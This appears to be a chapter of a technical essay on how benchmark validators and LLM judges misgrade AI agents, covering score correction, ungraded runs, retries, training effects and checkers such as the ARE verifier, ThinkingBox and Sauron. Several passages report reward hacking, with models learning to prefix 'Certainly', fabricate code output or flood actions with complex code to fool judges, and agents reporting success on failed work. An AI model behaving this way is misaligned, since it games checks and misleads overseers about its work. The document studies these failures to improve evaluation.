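Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. For the same validator, the correction changes a score of 47.5% to 0.425 / 0.85, or 50%.

To apply the correction, researchers usually have to estimate r and f by having people label a sample of runs. Dividing by r − f magnifies any error, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/(r − f)² (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). On the WebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, r was about 0.54 and f about 0.09, so a one-point error in the score becomes 2.2 points after correction. If r equals f, the validator passes successes and failures equally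 often, and the score contains no information about p.

The rates also have to apply to the agent being scored. With those WebArena rates, an agent that scored 60% would have a corrected success rate of 114%. This is impossible, so the validator's recall for that agent must be higher than 0.54, perhaps because the agent phrases its answers more conventionally.

Dividing the number of reported faults by the check's detection rate also doesn't help when a weak check finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports no faults, the corrected count is zero divided by 0.2, which is still zero, however many faults it missed.

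### How a better agent can score lower

When two agents share the same r and f, the validator shrinks the gap between their scores but keeps them in the right order, provided that r is greater than f. Different recall can reverse the order, even if the validator never passes a failed run. Suppose f = 0, and agent A often completes tasks in ways the validator doesn't recognise:

| Agent | True success rate | Recall | Score | Corrected with its own recall | Corrected with the average recall, 0.75 |
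|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 36% | 60% | 48% |
| B | 50% | 0.9 | 45% | 50% | 60% |

Every pass is a correctly completed task, but B, the worse agent, leads by nine points. Running more tasks would only make this incorrect ranking look more certain. Correcting both scores with the average recall widens B's lead to 12 points.

Across AgentRewardBench's five benchmarks, experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, while the official validators scored it three points lower.

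In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, applying the same correction to two models made the comparison between them worse. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an r − f of only 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++, which starts from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

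Although these were exam answers rather than agent runs, comparing two agents fairly also requires people to label runs from both.

### When the validator never runs

A run that the validator never grades usually counts as a failure, which lowers recall no matter how good the check is. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (November 2026) traced a 13-point gap on a public leaderboard to ungraded runs counted as failures.

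The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine language models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its steps. The Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to the benchmark, while the Generalist scaffold could handle many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist succeeded in 30% of runs, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling. The agent's flexibility appeared to make it much less successful.

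τ-bench compares the database with the goal state only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist typically did its work, sent a closing message and exited. The customer usually didn't answer with the signal, so the comparison never took place and HAL stored a reward of zero. The validator graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

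Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded runs. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, the same as Tool-Calling's. With DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 17% to 37%, compared with 38% for Tool-Calling. With o3, a gap of 11 points remained. Dividing the 30% by the share of runs that were graded would have given about 59%, which is too high because the ungraded runs succeeded less often.

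Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. Under τ-bench's rule, a run on such a task passes if the database is unchanged, so the agent may have done little for the customer in some of the newly passing runs. But the same rule already applied to Tool-Calling, and the Generalist's score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change. In all 23 newly passing runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change.

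Regrading saved runs can also produce wrong scores. Liu tried the official regrading command for τ²-bench (or tau2-bench), a follow-up to τ-bench. The command failed to recognise four files of telecom runs because of the agent's name, and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command reported no error. Even a correct and announced fix to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

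HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings about their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but left the archived numbers unchanged. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs graded next to each score. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have known to investigate the score.

People tend to blame the agent for validator errors. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a coding benchmark and found 28 defects in its validators, 24 of which rejected correct work. They had first blamed the model in all but one case.

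### Why retrying doesn't make a pass more reliable

A developer can also use a validator while an agent is working, letting the agent retry until an attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, retrying solves more tasks but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

Each attempt passes with probability s and is both correct and accepted with probability p·r. The chance that the first accepted answer arrives on attempt k and is correct is (1 − s)^(k−1) · p·r. Adding this up over N attempts gives the formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses for the chance of submitting a correct answer:

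S_N = (p·r / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. The factor in front, p·r / s, is the precision of a single attempt, and N doesn't appear in it. Take the validator with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and an agent that succeeds 5% of the time:

| Maximum attempts | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
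|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 90.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| 50 | 48% | 51% | 1% |

In every row, about 49% of the submitted answers are correct. If the same validator produced the published score, it would report 99% success after 50 attempts.

When tasks vary in difficulty, precision falls as the agent gets more attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. After one attempt, 94% of accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an accepted answer, but only 57% of those answers are correct. The agent solves more tasks than it does with one attempt, but the share of tasks for which it submits a wrong answer rises from about 3% to 43%.

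Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used a programming benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the validator and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks passed early and the hard ones remained. Weaker models also produced more false positives. For some, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test.

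Iyengar's later work adds that using more judges may not help either. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote lowers the precision limit when it raises the ratio of false acceptances to true ones, which happened on those problems but not on a set of science questions. Submitting the highest-scoring answer, instead of any answer that passes, can raise precision above the limit if the validator's top scores are especially reliable.

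The limit doesn't apply to an agent that learns from rejection. If a state-based check reports that ticket 412 still has Medium priority, the agent's next attempt is more likely to succeed. Earlier attempts can also hurt later ones. On a live help desk with no reset, for example, each retry starts with any damage the last one left.

### How errors affect training

Developers train agents on validators' verdicts mainly by keeping the runs that pass as examples to imitate, or by turning the verdicts into rewards. If developers filtered AgentRewardBench's WebArena runs with the official validators, they would discard nearly half of the successful runs, and about a fifth of the runs they kept would be failures.

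Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times, then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an agent attempts ticket 412 four times and saves the changes in only one attempt. If the validator fails that attempt, all four rewards are zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the validator passes both that attempt and one that only claimed success, training reinforces both equally.

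Several teams have measured these effects by adding errors to an accurate validator. Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained models to write short Python programs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) used sums with decimals. The table gives scores out of 100. Its figures for *Rate or Fate?* and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 papers.

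| Study | Added error | Score after training | Score without added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random, mostly false negatives, r − f = 0.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | Random, mostly false positives, r − f = 0.3 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reverses all test results for a task, 30% of the time | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 85.6 |
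| Egashira and colleagues | Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 85.6 |

Random validator errors mostly slow learning. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that the direction of learning depends on r − f, which also appears in the score correction. The model improves if r − f is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative.

Plesner and colleagues' results are less reassuring than their paper's title. Reversing every result for a task is a mild form of noise, because on average it weakens the training signal without changing its direction. Scores still dropped sharply at a noise rate of 40%. Reversing the results of individual attempts 10% of the time lowered the best score from 90 to 86. In a single training run, replacing the unit tests with a small LLM judge lowered the best score to 70.

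Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because the model can learn to trigger them. When the trigger was the word "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving once nearly every answer passed. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the triggering behaviour was at the start and whether it accompanied right or wrong answers. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. A validator that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

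The keyword search for "Priya" and "High" has this kind of fault. An agent can learn to write those words far more easily than it can learn to use the help desk.

False negatives did less harm in the same experiments. When the validator rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False negatives can still hurt results when training time is limited, because they delay learning. In *TinyV* (2025), a study of maths problems, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker averaged 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. Developers also tend to leave out problems that are hard to check, so models get less practice on them.

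### Evidence from training agents

Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how validator errors affect agent training, but a few now exist for agents that operate graphical interfaces. In *ZeroGUI* (2025), which uses a language model to judge each run, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The suggested reason is that a positive reward gives the agent a specific behaviour to repeat, while a negative one gives little guidance. ZeroGUI therefore queries the judge several times and can require a unanimous pass. *OS-Themis* (2026) also favours precision, but warns that if recall falls too low, rewards become so rare that learning slows and may become unstable.

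The choice of judge can measurably affect how well a trained agent performs. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes training a phone agent with four different judges and everything else fixed. Training with the best judge raised the agent's success rate from 19.7% to 23.9%. Since the comparison covers only language-model judges, it doesn't show how much a state-based check would add.

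Another approach is to adjust the rewards for the judge's known error rates, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026). That method assumes the rates stay roughly fixed, which is doubtful if the agent learns to trigger the errors. During training on *Gaia2* (2026), for example, an agent learned to fill its write actions with complicated code that caused the LLM judge to pass failed runs.

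Loopholes in state-based checks can have the subtler effect of leaving mistakes uncorrected. Abrich notes that training on AppWorld's tests would neither encourage the duplicate payment request nor correct it. *StateForge* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit for each required change to the data and subtracts credit for unintended ones. A duplicate would then lower the agent's reward if the comparison covers the table where it appears.

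## When the end state does not show whether the agent succeeded

A state-based check works when successful and failed runs leave different stored data. For some tasks, both leave identical data, so the designer needs other evidence, such as the agent's reply, a log of its actions or a judgement of what its writing means.

### Questions and impossible requests

When the task is a question, the validator has to grade the agent's reply, which should ideally be in a structured format like WebArena Verified's. *Gaia2*, a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone, grades the reply as an action. In its Search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the validator checks only the action of sending the answer, so the agent can look up the facts in any way.

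Impossible requests are harder to grade by end state because an agent that correctly refuses and an agent that does nothing both leave the database unchanged. An agent that gave only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. τ-bench can also require certain text in the agent's messages, but a task such as refusing to refund a non-refundable booking has no required text, so an agent that gives an empty response still passes.

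The same agent scored 6% on the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tested the agent that replies with all the data, which scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail ones.

Repeating the runs wouldn't expose the fault. A common reliability measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent passes it in all k attempts. Real agents usually score lower as k rises, but the empty-response agent scores 38% for every k, so it looks perfectly consistent.

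To recognise a proper refusal, the validator needs a log showing that the agent looked up the booking and a reply telling the customer why the request failed. In Gaia2's Ambiguity tasks, an agent fails unless it completes whatever is clear and then tells the user about the problem. An agent that refuses everything could still do well on tasks where refusal is correct, so a benchmark also needs similar requests that the rules allow.

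Another option is to make refusals leave a record. A help desk could require the agent to close a forbidden request with the reason "not permitted". A correct refusal would then change the database, and an ordinary state-based check could detect the change.

### Order, timing and changes that cancel out

Some instructions restrict when the agent may act. A shop may require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund, but the refund looks the same in the database if the agent asks afterwards. The validator needs an event log, a time-ordered record of what the agent and the environment did.

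A log also records changes that are later undone. If an agent closes ticket 413 by mistake and then reopens it, the log contains two writes, but the state diff for that ticket shows only a new last-edit time. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for EffectMatch, a program that checks an agent's changes before making them permanent. The check can compare individual writes, which keeps every change, or the data before and after, which keeps only the net change.

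Whether a reversed change matters depends on who could have noticed it before it was reversed. Closing ticket 413 for ten seconds may do no harm, but if the help desk emails customers when a ticket closes, reopening the ticket won't recall the email. Benchmark designers might also want to distinguish an agent that gets a task right immediately from one that makes mistakes and repairs them, since it may not always be possible to repair a mistake.

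A validator that counts every write can reject successful runs, because many repeated writes are harmless. Zhang and colleagues duplicated a write in 12 business tasks and ran each task three times. The duplicate changed the outcome in nine of the 36 runs, and the other 27 still reached the approved state. EffectMatch compared the resulting data and judged all 36 runs correctly. A rule that required the exact number of writes would also have rejected the 27 harmless runs.

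A validator can also check the state during a run, which helps when a condition has to hold at a particular moment. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes Agents Research Environments, the platform Gaia2 runs on. Designers can schedule checks within a scenario, for example to stop the run if the agent hasn't booked a cab within 30 seconds of the request.

### How the ARE verifier compares actions

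Gaia2's validator, the ARE verifier, compares the agent's write actions with a reference set that people prepared for each scenario. A write action changes something in an app or sends a message. The verifier ignores read actions, such as searching a mailbox, because there are many good ways to find the same information. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the agent used each write tool, and fail the run if the counts differ from the reference.
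2. Put the reference actions in an order that respects their dependencies.
3. For each reference action, look for an unused agent action that used the same tool.
4. Compare identifiers and other rigid values exactly. For free text, such as the body of an email, ask a language model whether the two versions are equivalent in the context of the task.
5. Check that every action on which this one depends came earlier.
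6. If the reference specifies a delay, check that the agent acted between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the specified time.
7. Pass the run if every reference action has a match.

Suppose the instruction about ticket 412 becomes "Ask Priya whether she can take ticket 412. If she hasn't replied after three minutes, assign it to her and set the priority to High." Priya never replies. The reference has a message to her, followed three minutes later by two separate edits, which can come in either order. Each run below also ends with a report to the user:

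| What the agent does | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages Priya, waits 3:10, assigns the ticket, sets the priority | Pass | All actions match |
| Messages Priya, waits 3:10, sets the priority, assigns the ticket | Pass | Neither edit depends on the other |
| Assigns the ticket, sets the priority, messages Priya | Fail | The edits came before the message |
| Messages Priya, waits 30 seconds, makes both edits | Fail | The edits came before 2:55 |
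| Messages Priya, waits 3:10, assigns the ticket to Sam, reassigns it to Priya, sets the priority | Fail | There are three edits instead of two |

All five runs leave the same message, assignee and priority. A state diff that ignored times would pass every one.

In scenarios with several turns, the verifier runs at the end of each turn, and the next turn starts only if the agent has passed so far. This could enforce a rule that the agent must ask the customer before issuing a refund. The reference for the first turn would contain only a question to the customer, so an agent that had already issued the refund would fail because of the extra write.

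Meta's researchers tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled with the correct verdict. They compared it with an LLM judge that received the agent's actions and the same criteria in a prompt. Both used the model Llama 3.3 70B:

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE verifier | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LLM judge alone | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs succeeded. Of the roughly 310 failures, the judge alone passed about 100, while the ARE verifier passed one or two. Since the judge also had the criteria, most of the improvement probably came from doing the counting, matching and ordering in code. A current model would probably do better on its own than Llama did, so the gap may now be smaller.

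The verifier's performance also depends on the model it uses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in place of Llama, precision was 0.98 and recall fell to 0.89, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the prompts for Llama.

The verifier treats only one set of write actions as correct for each task, so a run fails if the agent sends a message through the Messages app when the reference uses the Chats app. Gaia2's designers try to write tasks that rule out such alternatives. The labels may also not reveal some of these errors, because people recorded the verdict they expected from the verifier, which can differ from whether a user would have been satisfied.

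Validation is still weakest for free text. In Search tasks, where the reply is the only write action, an agent in training learned to fool the judge with complicated code. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the general style of the agent's messages.

### ThinkingBox and narrow questions of meaning

Many tasks don't need such close control over the agent's actions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that grades the end state and uses a model only for questions the data can't settle. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user and acts through a fixed set of tools.

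Every task has at least one check of the final data. In 30 tasks, a model also answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's last message. A run has to pass every check, as in τ-bench.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. A correct run adds the request to the booking and marks the ticket solved, with a code for the type of resolution. ThinkingBox computes a hash of the final database, a short string that in practice changes if any of the data changes, and compares it with the hash of the golden state.

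The agent must also warn the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. The database has no field for that warning, and there are many ways to phrase it, so ThinkingBox uses a model to answer the question "Does the response say the preference is subject to availability?" The booking change is checked in the database, so a run with the wrong database state fails even if the model wrongly answers yes.

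A hash is quick to compare but doesn't show why a run failed, so Li and colleagues examined the messages and tool calls. In about 10% of failed runs, averaged over 14 models, the agent had successfully changed something but left the data in the wrong state. Some of those agents also reported success.

ThinkingBox accepts different routes to a result, but this means it checks less of what the agent does along the way. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. However, correct behaviour can include getting confirmation before an irreversible update, and an agent graded only on the final data could skip that step and still pass. According to Microsoft's account, tests can use tool calls as evidence when a task requires or forbids a specific action, so a designer could add a check for confirmation where it matters.

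### Sauron, a judge that looks for evidence

A few yes-or-no questions are not enough to grade written or visual work. An agent can save a report under the right name and in the right folder, but with wrong figures or unreadable pages. Task designers often grade such work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model marks as met or unmet.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, an LLM judge that searches for the evidence behind each criterion. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. Three of the 30 criteria show why the judge needs more than that reply:

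| Criterion | Where the evidence is | What Sauron finds |
|---|---|---|
| The savings goal is $20,000 | Stored data | The goal is correct |
| The report's Amazon total matches the account data | Saved report and trajectory | The report has $1,147, but the account data gives $1,832.48 |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Trajectory | The lookup came first |

Sauron first groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence. For each group, a model searches the final data and the trajectory with small queries and proposes factual claims, each citing its source. Code checks exact values. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation, and it sees only the claim and the cited passage. A verdict counts only if claims that passed these checks support it.

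Some aspects of quality can be measured, though deciding whether a report is clear or useful still takes judgement. For example, Sauron's instructions tell the investigator to scan every sheet of a financial workbook for error cells, and to use the positions of words in a PDF to detect overlapping text.

The October 2026 results cover 2,586 criteria from 100 runs by a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8. People had marked about 30% of the criteria as unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, Sauron found 97% of these (recall), and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were right (precision). Both measures apply here to finding failures, rather than to recognising successes as they do elsewhere. Sauron's F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest competing judge, inspects the agent's files and data but not its trajectory, and scored 0.92.

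A validator can judge individual criteria accurately and still be unreliable on whole runs. Sauron's errors imply that it wrongly marked about 2.6% of met criteria as unmet. If such errors were independent, a run that met all its criteria, with the average number of 26, would have at least one marked unmet about half the time. This would make little difference to a partial score, but under an all-or-nothing rule Sauron would fail about half of such runs.

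Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron and the human labels differed, and found that most of the disagreements were about how to read a criterion. In 48 of the 65, Sauron applied the wording more strictly than the people did. Only three were about what the evidence showed, so clearer criteria would probably help more than further searching.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. The faults included made-up claims, attempts to game the grading, and writes that silently failed:

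| Judge | Main evidence | Faults detected | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Stored data and trajectory, through queries | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | Agent's reply and full trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Stored data and full trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | Changes in stored data | 58% | 50% |

Archipelago did badly overall because many of the faults were visible only in the trajectory. But it matched Sauron's perfect result on silent write failures, such as when an agent pressed Save on ticket 412 and nothing was saved. Gandalf and Autorubric flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones in this category. For these failures, comparing the data worked better than giving a judge the full trajectory.

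Sauron is expensive compared with a database query. Grading the 100 runs cost $298, or about $3 each, which would add up quickly in training. The tests covered only English tasks, and the first two sets of runs came from a single agent. Sanayei and colleagues haven't tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it, and they warn that text planted in a file could still mislead the models that check claims.

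### Inferring the state from a transcript

Every method so far needs stored data or a trustworthy log, and building an environment that supplies them can take a lot of work. AppWorld required about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at PayPal to avoid that work with proxy state-based evaluation, in which language models replace the database.

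The designer writes a scenario containing the user's goal, the starting facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour. One model plays the user, and others play the tools. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the whole transcript so far and records what the database would now contain. For example, if the agent asked a simulated help desk to assign ticket 412 to Priya and the reply was "Ticket 412 updated", the tracker would record Priya as the assignee. At the end, a judge compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

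Like a state-based check, this lets the agent take any route to the goal. It also lets a company test an agent before its real tools exist. But the inferred state can be wrong. Three people reviewed 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and judged 92% correct. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%.

Errors in the inferred state can also spread, because the models that simulate the tools read from it. When Chuang and colleagues used a weaker tracker, the share of runs in which the simulated tools returned made-up information rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

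The judge adds further uncertainty. In Chuang and colleagues' study, the judge and both human experts all agreed in only 82.7% of cases on whether the agent had completed the goal. The paper reports that the judge agreed with people more than 90% of the time, but that figure appears to be an average that includes two easier questions, about whether the simulated tools or user gave made-up information.

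Scores also depend on which models run the simulation and the grading. The table gives the percentage of goals completed under three arrangements:

| Agent | GPT-5 runs and judges | GPT-5 runs, Gemini judges | Gemini runs and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
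| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The ranking of the five agents stayed the same, which supports using the method to compare agents. The scores are less reliable, since GPT-5's fell by 10 points when only the judge changed.

Inferring the state is riskier still when the transcript comes from a real system. If the help desk software replies "Ticket 412 updated" but fails to save the change, the tracker cannot detect the failure. It would also miss changes that the software makes without reporting them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent marks an invoice as paid and a hidden database rule adds a notification that nobody approved, but the tool's reply mentions only the invoice.

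EffectMatch returns "exact" or "diverged" only when it has complete evidence of what changed, and "indeterminate" otherwise. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if it can't find enough evidence, so a gap in the records can count as a failure by the agent. A validator that has only a transcript can seldom rule out a hidden change or a failed save, so if it followed EffectMatch's rule, most of its verdicts on a real system would be "indeterminate".

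## When several end states are correct

Suppose the instruction becomes "Assign ticket 412 to Priya, set its priority to High and set a due date next week", and the help desk's clock is set to Wednesday 14 October 2026. Any date from Monday 19 to Friday 23 October satisfies the instruction, so there are at least five correct end states. If the benchmark's author chose Friday in the reference solution and saved the result as the golden state, an agent that picks Tuesday fails even though it followed the instruction.

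Let A be the set of end states that satisfy the instruction, and V the set that the validator accepts. A run is a false negative if it ends in A but outside V, and a false positive if it ends in V but outside A. With a golden state, V has one member, apart from differences in ignored fields. Recall then depends on which correct end state the agent tends to reach. On this task, it is 100% for an agent that always picks Friday, 0% for one that always picks Monday, and 20% for one that picks a weekday at random.

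False negatives also occur when the validator adds a condition that isn't in the instruction. For example, the author might have entered 17:00 as the due time, so an agent that picks Friday but leaves the time blank would fail. The added condition can also contradict the instruction. If the author recorded the golden state a week earlier, it would contain Friday 16 October, which is this week by the help desk's clock, and every correct run would fail.

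### Ways to accept more correct runs

Designers have several ways to bring V closer to A, each with its own risk:

| Remedy | Example for ticket 412 | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| List the alternatives | Store five golden states, one per weekday | Correct states missing from the list still fail |
| Use conditions instead of a golden state | Require a due date from 19 to 23 October | Errors that no condition covers pass |
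| Allow a tolerance | Accept one day either side, to allow for time zones | An agent that wrongly picks Sunday 18 October passes |
| Treat equivalent records as equal | Accept either of two accounts named Priya | The accounts may belong to different people |
| Make the instruction more exact | "Set the due date to Friday 23 October" | The task no longer tests whether the agent understands "next week" |

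Lists grow quickly. If the agent could also choose any of four categories for the ticket, the five golden states would become 20.

Conditions scale better, but they can miss relationships between fields. Suppose the agent also has to set a reminder for the day before the due date. If five due dates are acceptable, a validator that checked each field separately would accept 25 combinations of due date and reminder date, only five of which are correct. It needs a condition that the reminder falls exactly one day before the due date. It also needs a rule about unrequested changes.

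Writing the success conditions without looking at the reference solution helps keep that solution's arbitrary choices from becoming requirements. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin et al., 2026) does this for simulated laboratory robots. One language model writes the robot's program from a scientific protocol, and another writes the success conditions without seeing that program. But both work from the same interpretation of the protocol, so a misreading there would affect both the program and the conditions.

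Sometimes A is unclear. Saturday 24 October falls in next week, but a help desk that closes at weekends may not want tickets due then. Someone has to decide whether Saturday counts, or change the instruction to "a weekday next week".

### Unstated thresholds in simulated robotics

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, controlling simulated robots in three benchmarks. The validators read the simulator's state, such as the positions of objects and joints, and the agent couldn't see their conditions. About a quarter of the agent's failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, mentions this result.

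Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed runs. For each one, they read the transcript and the agent's files, found the condition in the validator's code and compared it with the end state the agent had measured. They then assigned the failure to one main cause:

| Main cause | LIBERO-PRO | CaP-Bench | RoboCasa365 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion not stated in the instruction | 42 | 1 | 36 | 79 |
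| Check contradicted the instruction | 17 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Agent ran out of time or turns dealing with undocumented machine behaviour | 15 | 0 | 125 | 140 |
| Object or force beyond the robot's limits | 12 | 0 | 63 | 75 |
| Agent's own error | 18 | 6 | 76 | 100 |
| Total | 104 | 7 | 302 | 413 |

The first two causes account for 98 failures, or 24%. They matter most on LIBERO-PRO, where they explain 59 of the 104 failures. If all 59 counted as successes, the agent's score there would rise from 87.0% to 94.4%.

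In 14 of these runs, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the validator required more than 140 mm. In another seven, the task was to put a bottle on a wine rack, and the agent laid it along a groove so that it wouldn't roll off. The validator accepted the bottle only if its base rested in a 22 mm band at the foot of the rack.

Not all 98 failures are false negatives. In 17 of the 79 runs with an unstated criterion, the agent's final check was less precise than the validator's. For example, some validators required a door to be within 0.5% of fully closed, and a user might agree that a door left slightly open isn't closed. Eight of the 19 contradictory checks required a 100 mm mug to fit in a 55 mm slot, which makes the task impossible. The clearest false negatives are nine runs in which the agent put the left moka pot on the stove, as instructed, but the validator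 checked the other pot.

Some fixes for these cases would also make the validator pass failed runs. Lowering the drawer threshold to 60 mm would pass all 14 runs, but it would also pass a drawer that is open too little to put anything in. Treating the two moka pots as equivalent would pass the nine correct runs, but also any run in which the robot moved the wrong pot. Correcting the pot's name in the validator would fix the error without that risk.

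Unstated criteria can also favour some agents over others. Developers use LIBERO's demonstrations to train robot controllers, and when Chu and colleagues replayed them, the drawer typically ended 156 mm open. A controller trained on these demonstrations could learn to open the drawer far enough, while an agent given only the instruction would have to guess how far to open it.

Chu and colleagues classified the failures by reading the records of one model's runs. They couldn't determine the cause of five LIBERO-PRO failures and counted them as cases of unstated criteria. They didn't review passes, so the study gives no estimate of false positives.

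### Tests written for one particular fix

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug or feature, and the validator runs hidden tests on the changed code. Like a state-based check, this grades the finished work. But the tests were written to check the change that originally fixed the bug or added the feature.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from the older SWE-bench Verified. A date-entry form in Django, a web framework, crashed when someone entered a very large number, and the task was to stop the crash. The hidden test required the code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task description didn't mention. A fix that returned the user's invalid input, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

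In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways:

- AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
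- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the result as about 30%. The detailed reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so the true share could be higher.

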